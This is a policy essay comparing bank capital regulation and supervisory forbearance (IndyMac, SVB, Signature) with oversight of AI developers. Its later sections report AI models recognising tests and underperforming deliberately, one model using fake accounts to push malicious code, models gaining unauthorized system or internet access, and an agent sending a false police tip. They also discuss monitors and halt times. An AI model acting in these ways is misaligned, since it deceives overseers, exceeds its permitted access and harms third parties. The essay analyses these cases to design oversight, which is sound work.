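This lending kept workers and equipment in weak firms. Blattner and colleagues calculate that the resulting misallocation explains about 22 percent of the fall in Portugal's productivity in 2012. That figure is less certain than the finding about lending, because it also depends on a model of how efficiently firms use their workers and equipment. The study is a reason for caution about raising capital thresholds, which GAO suggested in 2011, because raising them during a recession gives weak banks more reason to hide losses.

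German banks moved from fixed risk weights to their own risk models at different times, which let Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) compare loans under the two systems in *The limits of model-based regulation*. An earlier version of the paper reported that the models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the banks' own models had lower risk weights but defaulted more often. Banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew the loans were riskier. The 2021 version adds that banks with more to gain from underreporting risk did more of it, which honest modeling errors would not easily explain.

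Large loans offer a more direct test, because several banks often lend to the same borrower together. In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), banks with less capital reported lower risk than the other banks in the same lending group. The difference was greater for large, risky and opaque loans. The pattern held after adjusting for permanent differences between banks, such as some being consistently more optimistic than others.

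*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses trading losses as another way to check banks' estimates. Under the rules at the time, a bank using its own model reported a daily trading loss that it expected to exceed on only one day in a hundred, or two or three days a year. In the quarter after a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded the reported figure substantially more often. The underreporting was worst when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when supervisors most need accurate figures.

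*Bank valuation and accounting discretion during a financial crisis* (Huizinga and Laeven, 2012) compares the book and market values of banks' property-related assets during the US mortgage crisis. The book values were too high, especially at bigger banks. Banks with many mortgage-backed securities set aside less for bad loans, and distressed banks used their discretion in classifying these securities to inflate their accounts. This evidence is weaker than the lending-group comparison. Market prices can fall too far in a panic, so a gap between book and market value does not prove manipulation, though the classification choices are harder to explain innocently.

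### IndyMac's backdated capital

IndyMac Bank, a California thrift, relied heavily on brokered deposits, which only well-capitalized banks may accept without special permission. In spring 2008 its auditor, Ernst & Young, reviewed the accounts for the quarter ending March 31 and proposed corrections. Together with earlier unrecorded corrections, these would have taken IndyMac's total capital ratio below 10 percent. American Banker's *OTS Official Suspended for IndyMac Backdating* put the corrected ratio at 9.98 percent.

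On May 9, IndyMac's chief executive and the audit partner spoke by phone with a regional director of the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which had replaced the Federal Home Loan Bank Board as the thrifts' supervisor. According to the Treasury inspector general's report *OTS Involvement With Backdated Capital Contributions by Thrifts* (2009), the chief executive asked whether IndyMac could record new capital from its parent company as if it had arrived by March 31, and the director agreed. The parent paid in $50 million that day, and IndyMac backdated $18 million of it, the amount it needed to stay in the top category.

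OTS finished an examination on June 20 and gave IndyMac the worst possible rating. The agency took no formal enforcement action until early July, according to ProPublica, and closed the thrift on July 11. The failure cost the Deposit Insurance Fund an estimated $10.7 billion.

John Reich, the head of OTS, called the $18 million "a relatively small factor" in the failure and pointed out that IndyMac's brokered deposits were already falling. He was probably right, because an honest report would have brought the first restrictions only two months before the thrift closed, when most of its losses were already in its loans. The case matters more as evidence against the idea that a numerical trigger takes the decision away from the supervisor, since the supervisor helped to change the number.

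The backdating came to light after the US securities regulator examined the auditor's files, which contained a note of the call. The FDIC's inspector general passed the note to its counterpart at the Treasury. OTS then searched its records and found five more thrifts that had backdated capital. At one of them, OTS's senior deputy director had ordered the backdating, and by February 2009 that thrift was critically undercapitalized. Another backdated capital over examiners' objections, and OTS let the figures stand. OTS made only one of the six thrifts correct its reports.

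One thrift's chief financial officer told examiners that losing well-capitalized status could cut off the thrift's brokered deposits and create a liquidity crisis. When falling below one threshold has such serious consequences, a supervisor who fears a run may want to keep the bank above it as much as the bank's managers do.

### Output floors, audits and penalties

International bank supervisors agreed in 2017 on an output floor, which limits how much a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own risk models. Under the full rule, a bank's risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5 percent of the total under the standard weights. If the standard weights give $1,000 million and the bank's models give $600 million, the bank must use $725 million. Its minimum total capital, at 8 percent, rises from $48 million to $58 million.

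There is little evidence yet of how well the floor works. The EU began phasing it in at 50 percent in 2025 and plans to reach the full level in 2030. At 50 percent, it would not affect the example bank. The floor also cannot stop a bank from hiding losses on its loans, because the standard weights apply to the same book values. Behn and colleagues argued in a brief for the Cato Institute that more complicated rules were unlikely to make banks safer and that simpler, more transparent ones would work better. The tangible-equity test for closing US banks is simple because it uses no risk weights, but a bank can still overstate its equity.

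Audits have been better at finding problems than at forcing anyone to act. IndyMac's auditor spotted the shortfall, then accepted the backdated capital only because OTS had approved it. Its staff told the inspector general that they did not know of the accounting guidance on the subject. In India, inspectors caught Yes Bank understating its bad loans, but this did not bring the bank under PCA. A trigger should therefore use the examiner's corrected figure as soon as it is available, even if the firm disputes it.

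Penalties deter manipulation only if they exceed the gain from it. Under the trading rules that Begley and colleagues studied, a bank's capital requirement was roughly its reported risk figure times a multiplier. The multiplier was 3 if losses exceeded the figure on no more than four days in a year, and rose to 4 at ten days or more. Suppose a bank's true figure is $15 million but it reports $10 million. Even with a multiplier of 4, its requirement is about $40 million, which is less than the $45 million it would face if it reported the true figure and had a multiplier of 3.

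- Honest report: 3 × 15 = $45 million
- False report, not yet detected: 3 × 10 = $30 million
- False report, with the highest multiplier: 4 × 10 = $40 million

Even with the highest multiplier, the bank needs $5 million less capital than if it had been honest. Supervisors could also reject the model. That threat would be much stronger, but only if banks believed supervisors would carry it out.

OTS tightened its rules in January 2009. A parent company's promise of money would count as capital for a quarter only if the parent had made a binding commitment before the quarter ended and paid before the accounts came out. OTS also planned an automatic check for amended reports that showed more equity than the originals. Both measures were sensible and easy to carry out, and the check would have flagged a change like IndyMac's without relying on the official who had approved it. The regional director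 went on administrative leave and later retired. In 2010 Congress decided to abolish OTS.

### Tests that developers run on themselves

AI developers have more control over their results than banks do. They largely choose the tests, run them, decide what counts as passing and write the report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons since the previous report. Anthropic may have had good reasons for these changes, but a bank cannot change the capital levels below which it is classed as undercapitalized.

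A developer can also get a low score without falsifying anything, by putting little effort into testing. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task on one attempt in five. If testers count only its first attempt, it scores 20 percent on such tasks. If they give it ten independent attempts and count any success, it scores about 89 percent. The second figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can keep trying. Better prompts and tools can make a similar difference. Yet five of the 12 safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, those of Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA, did not address how to draw out a model's full abilities.

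Even careful testers can run out of tasks that are hard enough. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted earlier trends. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had stopped distinguishing between strong models, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). When tests reach this point, the assessment depends on judgement, and in a company's own report its employees make that judgement.

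Self-reported figures can also contain honest mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of the models' activity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Staff noticed the omission while gathering records for METR. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Knowing that outsiders would look at the records led the company to correct its count.

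AI regulators have some advantages over bank supervisors. A developer wants customers to know how capable its model is, so a regulator can compare the developer's marketing with its safety reports. Outside testers can also repeat a test on the same model, whereas supervisors cannot rerun a loan to see how often it defaults. A regulator could have the developer's testers and outsiders test the same model and compare their results, much as Plosser and Santos compared the risk estimates of banks lending to the same borrower.

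This comparison could support an equivalent of the output floor. For example, the regulator could require a developer's score to count as at least 90 percent of the outside testers' score. If the developer reported 45 percent and outsiders got 60, the model would count as scoring 54. Mehta's metric for testing hours already gives more weight to testers with greater independence and access. But the reliability of a floor based on outside tests depends on the quality of those tests, and the outsiders may have less time and worse tools than the developer.

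### Models that recognize a test

An AI model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, whereas a loan performs the same whether or not an examiner is reviewing it. Volkswagen's diesel cars are therefore a closer comparison than anything in banking. Their software detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them, and researchers discovered the difference by measuring emissions on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it.

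A model that recognizes a test may follow its safety rules more carefully than usual or hide an ability, and either can distort the results. Mehta cites research from 2024 in which models deliberately underperformed on tests they recognized.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, encountered the first problem after a test in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. The institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, and newer models behaved better. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organizations disagreed about whether the newer models had improved through training or had recognized that they were in a test. If the newer models behaved better because they recognized the test, relaxing restrictions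 on them because of their scores would be a mistake.

Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that its models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. METR (2026) raised the same concern in March about the company's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) adds that nobody can easily tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on published tests of alignment, which is how well their behavior matches what their developers intend. Cotra concludes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control.

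A regulator could check test results against records of how a model behaves in ordinary use, as the researchers did with cars. This would catch common misbehavior but would be less useful for rare, serious acts, which a model might not have had an opportunity to commit. Good behavior in a test is therefore weaker evidence for lifting a restriction than bad behavior is for imposing one.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

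Anthropic has let METR review several of its risk assessments. In May 2026, METR examined the claim in the company's February report that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, and concluded that the report did not adequately support it (METR 2026).

The August report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from "very low" in February. Misaligned models pursue aims their developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's October assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's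 methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reason for the rating matters more to a schedule of restrictions than the rating itself. If risk is low because models cannot yet do much harm, the next model could raise it even if the developer's safeguards stay the same. A comparable bank would have borrowers who were all still paying, but its supervisor would have no reliable way to tell whether they would continue.

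The October review was a fairly light check. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but did neither. After feedback from Anthropic, METR clarified some wording and improved part of its methodology but did not change any of its conclusions. METR thus publicly disagreed with a company that could have stopped it, whereas IndyMac's auditor had accepted an improper entry on a supervisor's word. But Anthropic's restraint in this case does not oblige other companies to do the same.

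METR had much more access for two documents it published in November, but the results were harder for outsiders to check. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that the evidence could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. This is a reasonable compromise for trade secrets, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

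In October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, along with company computers and office space. Anthropic cannot veto their published risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared such evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks.

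Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has also disclosed that some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and an accountant with similar ties to a client might have to step aside. The objection about access is hard to answer, because a bank cannot deny its examiners access when it dislikes their findings. METR's public criticism of Anthropic is some evidence that it is independent, but doesn't show what METR would do if a harsh finding could lead Anthropic to withdraw access.

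Legal authority would solve only part of this problem. OTS had the power it needed over IndyMac and used it to help the thrift avoid a restriction. Other agencies discovered this because they could read the auditor's files without asking OTS or IndyMac. A law for AI developers could likewise give a second public body, separate from the developer's usual evaluators, the right to see the original test records.

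## Gradual decline, sudden failure and the time needed to act

Even honest measurements can come too late to act on. An intervention ladder depends on trouble passing through its levels slowly enough for the restrictions at each level to do some good. Some banks that failed after 2007 declined that slowly, but others did not. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) and Signature Bank, which failed two days apart in March 2023, never reached PCA's lower levels.

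### The timing condition

A restriction can prevent a harm only if

r + d + e < h

Here *r* is the time between a firm crossing a trigger and the regulator learning of it, *d* is the time the regulator takes to decide, *e* is the time the restriction takes to work, and *h* is the time between crossing the trigger and the harm. A regulator can shorten *r* by measuring more often, *d* by planning its response in advance, and *e* by choosing restrictions that work quickly. Setting the trigger earlier lengthens *h* but causes more false alarms.

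Suppose a bank's capital falls below the minimum at some point in a 91-day quarter, and its quarterly report is due 30 days after the quarter ends. If the bank and its supervisor use all the time that PCA normally allows, the steps take this long:

| Step | Days since capital fell below the minimum |
|---|---|
| The quarter ends | 0 to 91 |
| The report is due, and limits on dividends and growth start | 30 to 121 |
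| The bank's plan to restore its capital is due | 75 to 166 |
| The supervisor decides on the plan | 135 to 226 |

For the limits on dividends and growth, *d* is zero, because Congress made the decision in 1991. The plan takes much longer, and a bank may still have to find investors after its plan is approved. The rule that a bank must report a change of category within 15 days could bring the first limits forward by more than three months, but only if the bank has recognized its losses.

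### How quickly banks decline

Nearly half of the failed banks in GAO's 2011 study had been undercapitalized for two quarters or fewer. Some of them could have failed while a supervisor was still reviewing their capital restoration plans. Of the 270 banks that went through PCA and then failed, 108 skipped its first restrictive level. When they first fell below the minimum capital requirement, 69 were already significantly undercapitalized and 39 were critically undercapitalized.

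*Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) describes a much slower process. It uses the accounts of about 37,000 US banks from 1863 to 2024, 5,120 of which failed. On average, a failing bank's assets grew by 34 percent after inflation between ten and three years before it failed, then shrank. At banks that failed after 1959, bad loans rose by 10 percentage points in the five years before failure, and capital fell by 8 percent of assets.

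Correia and colleagues then tested whether a simple model could predict which banks would fail. They measured its accuracy by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen failing bank as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor, where 50 percent is no better than guessing. For failures since 1959, the model scored about 95 percent one year ahead and about 80 percent five years ahead, using only data available at the time. Almost all of its accuracy one year ahead came from a bank's income relative to its assets. Earnings were among the tripwires that GAO proposed in 1991 and Congress left out.

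These two sets of findings can describe the same banks, because GAO measured how quickly capital fell. In one of GAO's case studies, examiners had rated the bank 3 on the five-point scale by January 2006. They rated part of its business 4 in November 2007, and its supervisor took a first enforcement action in January 2008. The bank did not enter PCA until March 31, 2009, when it was already critically undercapitalized. Its capital category changed suddenly, but examiners had known about its problems for more than three years.

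That bank was not unusual. Among failed banks that supervisors had put on a watch list, the median time from listing to failure was 631 days, nearly three times as long as the slowest timetable above. Yet in a group of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half faced no enforcement action until their last 180 days. That share fell to about 22 percent for later failures, so supervisors could act sooner once they expected trouble. But examiners' ratings could change abruptly. About 65 percent of failed banks skipped an overall rating of 3, typically worsening from 2 to 4 in a single quarter.

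Supervisors may have created some of the long decline before failure that *Failing Banks* documents. Correia and colleagues point out that modern bank failures are mostly supervisory decisions, and that slow decisions make failures easier to predict. Insured depositors also add money to failing banks, which keeps them open longer. But the slow decline is at least partly real, because failures were fairly predictable before federal deposit insurance too. The paper's model scored about 85 percent when predicting failures one year ahead for 1863–1934, and it predicted failures with large withdrawals about as well as the others.

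Even when bank failures are predictable, forecasting them can produce many false alarms. A model set to wrongly flag 10 percent of surviving banks would catch 92 percent of the modern failures. But only about 0.34 percent of banks failed within a year, so out of 10,000 banks, the model would correctly flag 31 of the 34 that fail and wrongly flag nearly 1,000 that survive. Like GAO's model, it is better suited to choosing which banks to examine than to deciding which to restrict.

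### Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank

SVB's customers were mostly technology and life-science companies and their investors. Its parent company's assets grew from $71 billion to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, part of its review of the failure. Most of the new money came from deposits above the insurance limit, and SVB put much of it into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose.

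Signature, a New York bank, lent mainly against commercial property and later to private equity funds. It also took deposits from cryptocurrency companies. Its assets grew from $50.6 billion at the end of 2019 to $118.4 billion at the end of 2021. By the end of 2022, about 90 percent of its deposits were uninsured, according to an internal review by the FDIC (2023). About 60 customers, each with more than $250 million in the bank, held about 40 percent of all deposits.

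In 2021 Signature exceeded one of its own risk limits, a 10 percent limit tied to growth in deposits from digital-asset companies. It then raised the limit to 35 percent of its total assets instead of slowing that growth. In 2022 customers withdrew $17.6 billion more than they deposited, Signature increased its lending, and its cash fell from $29.8 billion to $6.1 billion. Including government securities, its liquid assets equaled about a third of its deposits.

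According to GAO, common equity at the end of 2022 was still 12 percent of risk-weighted assets at SVB's parent and 10 percent at Signature, well above the 6.5 percent standard for a well-capitalized bank. The FDIC's Office of Inspector General (FDIC OIG 2023) confirmed that Signature counted as well capitalized under PCA.

On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling investments to cover withdrawals and planned to raise $2.25 billion in new capital. The same day Silvergate, a California bank with many cryptocurrency customers, announced that it would wind down. SVB's shares crashed the next morning, and investors urged one another by text and social media to withdraw their money. By evening customers had withdrawn more than $40 billion, nearly a quarter of SVB's deposits at the end of 2022. Its managers expected customers to withdraw another $100 billion the following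 day, but California's regulator closed the bank first. CBS News' *Federal Reserve report blames Silicon Valley Bank execs* reported the Federal Reserve's finding that the run took hours, while the runs of 2008 took days.

At noon on March 10, Signature's president was still rejecting examiners' concerns about the bank's uninsured deposits. The run began that afternoon, and customers asked to withdraw 20 percent of the bank's deposits. Signature tried to borrow from the Federal Reserve against its loans to private equity funds, but many of those loans did not qualify as collateral. By the afternoon of March 12, it had $7.9 billion in outgoing payment requests and about $3 billion to meet them, according to National Mortgage News' *FDIC largely blames poor management for Signature's failure*. New York's regulator closed the bank that day.

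Supervisors had known about problems at Signature Bank and Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) since 2018, long enough to act before the runs. When Signature failed, it had still not fully carried out the FDIC's 2018 recommendations on liquidity stress tests and emergency funding. The FDIC rated Signature satisfactory overall until March 11, 2023, the day before it closed, when it cut the rating from 2 to 5. In 2020, Federal Reserve examiners noticed that SVB's stress tests did not show what would happen in a crisis lasting 30 days or less. The Federal Reserve downgraded SVB in June 2022 and began work on an enforcement action that summer, but had not finished it eight months later. It is still studying SVB's failure, and in March 2026 its vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, announced that it had hired an outside reviewer (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed's Bowman says new external review of Silicon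 Valley Bank failure underway*).

To stop the runs from spreading, the government guaranteed all deposits at both banks on March 12, and the Federal Reserve created a new lending program for other banks. These emergency measures were outside PCA. The FDIC put the two failures' cost to the Deposit Insurance Fund at $18.5 billion and attributed $15.8 billion of that to covering uninsured deposits, according to testimony republished on the Compliance Alliance website.

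### Slow weakening and sudden collapse

Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Failures*, use a simple model to distinguish a bank's weakening from the run that closes it. Suppose a bank has $20 million in cash and $80 million in loans, and owes its depositors $90 million. If a run forces it to close, its loans lose 10 percent of their value.

- The bank is insolvent if its loans are worth less than 90 − 20 = $70 million.
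- A run can bring it down if they are worth less than 70 / (1 − 0.10) = $77.8 million.

When the loans are worth between $70 million and $77.8 million, the bank survives if its depositors stay and fails if they run. At the top of that range, its capital is still about 8 percent of its assets, well above the 5 percent leverage standard for a well-capitalized bank. Loan losses could take years to bring the bank into the range, but a run could then cause it to fail in a day.

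More cash would make the bank safer even with the same capital. If it had $40 million in cash and $60 million in loans, the loans would have to lose 7.4 percent of their value, instead of 2.8 percent, before a run could make it fail. A ladder could therefore include a trigger for cash and uninsured deposits as well as capital.

Runs have seldom destroyed strong banks. Correia and colleagues estimate that between 8 and 22 percent of national bank failures before federal deposit insurance involved a run on a solvent bank, depending on how much value the failure destroyed. The 2023 failures fit this pattern, since both banks had weakened before their depositors ran.

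A trigger based on growth would have given supervisors enough time at Signature. The bank's assets grew by 46 percent in 2020, more than the median for similar banks over all of 2019–21. Its supervisor would have seen the figure by the end of January 2021, 25 months before the run. That would have been enough time even if agreeing on a plan had taken six months and finding steadier deposits had taken another year, whereas a restriction imposed on March 9, 2023, just before the run, could have done almost nothing.

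### AI risks that build up and AI risks that arrive at once

Some dangers at AI developers also grow slowly. A company may give its AI agents access to more systems each month while its staff review less of what they do. Its security may fall behind as its models become more valuable to thieves. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*, an SVB director told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth. A fast-growing AI developer could have the same problem. Monthly or quarterly figures could reveal such weakening in time, but the harm that follows may come much faster.

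| Event | What may build up beforehand | How fast the harm could begin | Last chance to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new model is far more capable than the last | Research progress and computing power | As soon as people use the model | Before wide use, including by staff |
| A developer publishes a dangerous model's weights | The model's abilities | Within hours | Before publication |
| Someone steals the weights | Weak security | Within hours or days | Before the thief finishes copying |
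| An agent takes harmful actions | Wider access and less human review | Within seconds or minutes | While the agent is running |

A new model can improve on its predecessor enough to skip a level. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 81 percent on a hacking test on which its predecessor had scored 33 percent. In the earlier example, with an early-warning threshold at 40 percent and a danger level at 60, a jump of that size would pass both at once, and the developer would have no time to prepare safeguards between them. Similarly, 40 percent of the failed banks in PCA skipped its first restrictive level. Testing unfinished versions during training could show some of the rise before the final model was ready.

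AI developers can also release new models faster than bank supervisors work. Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to November 18, 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Under PCA, a bank and its supervisor can spend 105 days, more than twice as long, on a capital plan. Not every release is a major advance, but one of the four, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored nine points higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's index. A regulator that followed the banking timetable could still be considering a plan for one model after the developer had replaced it with a stronger one.

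AI regulators do have one advantage over bank supervisors, because a developer can keep a finished model on its servers until someone has tested it, whereas a bank's loans go bad whether or not its supervisor is ready. If the law forbids wide use until the test results are in, the regulator can take longer to read them and decide before harm from wide use begins, though this delays the model's release. It does not help with harm during training or testing, such as when an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access, which led the company to pause work on its most capable models in September 2026.

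Publishing a model's weights is a harder case, because nobody can recall the copies. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and made the weights public on November 4. If a regulator had proposed a restriction on the day of release and allowed the OCC's usual 14 days for a response, the response period would have ended on November 6, two days too late to stop publication.

A developer can lengthen *h* for theft by limiting how fast data can leave the servers that hold a model's weights. If the weights take up one terabyte, a thief with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy them in a little over two hours. If the developer limited all outgoing data from those servers to 10 megabits per second, copying would take more than nine days, which could be long enough for staff to notice and cut the connection. The limit has to be in place before the theft starts, so a regulator should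 require it when a model becomes valuable enough to steal, without waiting for signs of an intrusion.

### Stopping an agent and noticing that it needs to be stopped

An AI agent can do damage faster than a bank run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An agent that takes ten actions a second can take up to 350 more in that time. If a person first spends ten minutes checking an alert, the agent can take another 6,000. Speeding up the decision would therefore help much more than speeding up the halt.

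Noticing the problem can take longer still. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The harm was small because the site had marked the tip as spam, but Anthropic took two months in total to detect and report the incident, which the police called "unacceptable," according to Fortune. A system that can stop a job in 35 seconds does not help if nobody notices the problem for weeks. A regulator should ask developers to measure the time from an agent's first harmful action to the halt, and could test it by staging harmless incidents without warning the staff who watch for them.

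Automatic monitoring could cut that time to seconds if the monitor can stop a job without waiting for a person. It would also stop many harmless jobs. Suppose each halt costs $200 in lost work and one halt in 700 prevents real damage. The developer then loses $140,000 for each harmful incident it prevents. That is a low price for preventing a serious breach, but a high one for preventing another false tip that a spam filter would have caught. The same alert would be far too weak a reason to withdraw a model for six months, so a person should review the evidence before a short halt becomes a longer restriction.

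## Automatic duties or supervisors' judgement: the US and EU records

PCA never required supervisors to act on the weaknesses they had found at Signature Bank and SVB, because Congress had let supervisors decide when problems other than low capital called for action. The EU gives its supervisors even more discretion, with powers to intervene early but no duty to use them.

### The case for binding supervisors in advance

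A supervisor who closes a bank takes the blame immediately, while the consequences of waiting come later and often fall on a successor. Owners, borrowers and politicians may press for delay, as India's government did in 2018.

A binding rule can also change how banks behave. Suppose a bank is short of capital, and raising more would cost its owners $3 million. If they do nothing, the supervisor can close the bank, which costs the owners their $6 million stake and the public $5 million in disruption. Or the supervisor can wait, which costs the public $4 million on average. A supervisor who is free to choose will wait, and the owners, expecting this, will not raise the capital. If the law requires closure, the owners will spend $3 million to save $6 million, and the public will pay nothing.

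The theoretical paper *Bank Capital Forbearance* describes forbearance as a commitment problem of this kind. In its model, supervisors with little credibility intervene at more banks but still allow more forbearance. The problem is worse when the government can afford to help only a few banks, because each bank then has less reason to raise capital if others do not.

A binding rule also has disadvantages. If no investor will provide capital during a recession, the supervisor in the example must close the bank anyway, and the public pays $5 million instead of $4 million. Legislators must also choose the trigger before they know what will cause the next crisis. Of the 29 experts in GAO's 2011 survey, six put less prescriptive restrictions and deadlines among their top three changes to PCA, while three chose stricter ones. More of them wanted to change what PCA measured or where it set the thresholds.

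Both arguments apply to AI. Some companies have revised their own safety commitments, which is an argument for rules they cannot change. But tests of AI models go out of date much faster than capital ratios do, so a law that relied on one test could soon be useless.

### A model in which forbearance can be right

In *Forbearance and prompt corrective action*, Kocherlakota and Shim (2005) ask what a supervisor should do when the property securing banks' loans collapses in value. In their model, borrowers repay only because they would otherwise lose the collateral. Once it is worthless, they can repay nothing and keep their projects, even profitable ones. Taxpayers insure depositors only if they expect to collect enough in good times to cover payouts in bad times.

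In a two-year example of the model, depositors provide $100 for projects that grow by 10 percent a year, to $121. Each year the collateral either holds up or becomes permanently worthless. If it holds up for both years, depositors and taxpayers can collect $121. After a collapse, they can collect only by liquidating the projects at once, which returns up to $100. Liquidating after one year gives up the second year's growth, a loss that doesn't arise at the end. Taxpayers will agree to the arrangement only if total expected repayments are at least $100.

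| Chance each year that the collateral holds up | Expected repayments with no liquidation | Expected repayments if only a second-year collapse leads to liquidation | Best response to a first-year collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $109.20 | Not needed | Let the projects continue |
| 85% | $87.42 | $100.17 | Let the projects continue |
| 80% | $77.44 | $93.44 | Liquidate about a third of the projects at once |

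At 80 percent, for example, the collateral has a 64 percent chance (0.8²) of lasting both years, which contributes $77.44 (64 percent of $121). The chance of a collapse in the second year is 16 percent, so liquidating then adds $16. The remaining $6.56 has to come from liquidating after a first-year collapse, which has a 20 percent chance, so that liquidation must recover $32.80 ($6.56 / 0.20) of the original $100.

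The best response to a collapse therefore depends on how likely it seemed beforehand. The supervisor should let banks and their borrowers continue if the collapse was a great surprise, but act promptly if it was fairly likely, even though the banks' losses may be the same in both cases.

Kocherlakota and Shim suggest that Japanese supervisors may have been right to avoid closing banks after land prices fell in the early 1990s. They do not estimate how likely that fall had seemed, so this is only a possibility. Their model also leaves out the risk that managers of weak banks will gamble. Shim included managers' hidden effort and hidden returns in an earlier model, which supports acting promptly but choosing between closure and rescue at random, a method few legislatures would accept.

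The model also doesn't support leaving the decision to supervisors, because its forbearance is part of a contract that everyone accepts before the collapse. A law could follow this approach by suspending closures after a sudden nationwide fall in property prices but not after one bank's own bad lending. Without such a rule, a supervisor who wanted to delay could call almost any crash unforeseeable. In *Zombie Lending and Policy Traps*, Acharya, Lenzu and Wang (2021) also find that large shocks can justify forbearance, but they warn that too much support can lead weakly capitalized banks to lend to failing firms.

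### What US supervisors did with early warnings

GAO reviewed 252 failed banks and found that 82.5 percent had been on a watch or review list in their last two years. The median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Among failed banks that examiners had given an overall rating of 3, the median time from that rating to failure was 508 days.

Action often came much later. Of the 60 sampled banks that failed by mid-2009, about 28 percent faced no enforcement action other than under PCA until their last 90 days. For later failures, the share fell to about 8 percent. Supervisors may have learned from the first failures, but they also had more time to act at banks that survived further into the crisis.

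Four of the eight banks that GAO studied in detail show how much the order of events varied.

| Bank | On a watch or review list | First enforcement action outside PCA | First undercapitalized or worse | Failed by March 2011? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | December 2007 | June 2009 | September 2009 | Yes |
| B | December 2006 | July 2007 | September 2008 | No |
| C | June 2007 | July 2008 | Never | Yes |
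| D | September 2009 | August 2009 | March 2009 | No |

Supervisors took 18 months to act at Bank A, which was undercapitalized three months later. They acted within seven months at Bank B, which had not failed by March 2011. This comparison does not prove that faster action saved Bank B, because GAO chose the eight banks for variety and Bank B may have been stronger to begin with.

Capital is usually a lagging indicator, but at Bank D it gave the earlier warning. The bank was already significantly undercapitalized in March 2009, but examiners rated it 2, or satisfactory, until October, when they cut the rating to 5. Replacing the capital trigger with examiners' ratings would have delayed mandatory action at this bank.

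### Escalation procedures since 2023

The three federal supervisors have different policies for responding to a poor rating. GAO reported in November 2024 that the OCC will probably take formal enforcement action against a bank with an overall rating of 3, while the Federal Reserve generally starts with informal action and the FDIC typically takes either formal or informal action. Examiners can also escalate for other reasons, and the Federal Reserve's guidance lists ten factors for them to consider. But GAO found in March 2024 that the Federal Reserve's procedures often included no measurable criteria.

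For its November report, GAO reviewed documents from 60 institutions and interviewed 109 examiners. FDIC examiners at two banks complained that managers had changed their conclusions without consulting them or had been unreceptive to differing views. Unlike the other two agencies, the FDIC also did not require the managers overseeing its work at large banks to change banks after a few years. GAO recommended that it consider doing so to keep managers from forming close relationships with the banks, but the FDIC disagreed. The interviews do not show how common these problems were. Still, requiring action only after an official finding would do little good if managers could change the finding first.

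The FDIC has since built better systems for tracking its recommendations to banks, and GAO considers that reform complete. GAO reports that the Federal Reserve has trained examiners to write clearer criticisms, but in August 2026 the Fed was still reviewing its escalation procedures.

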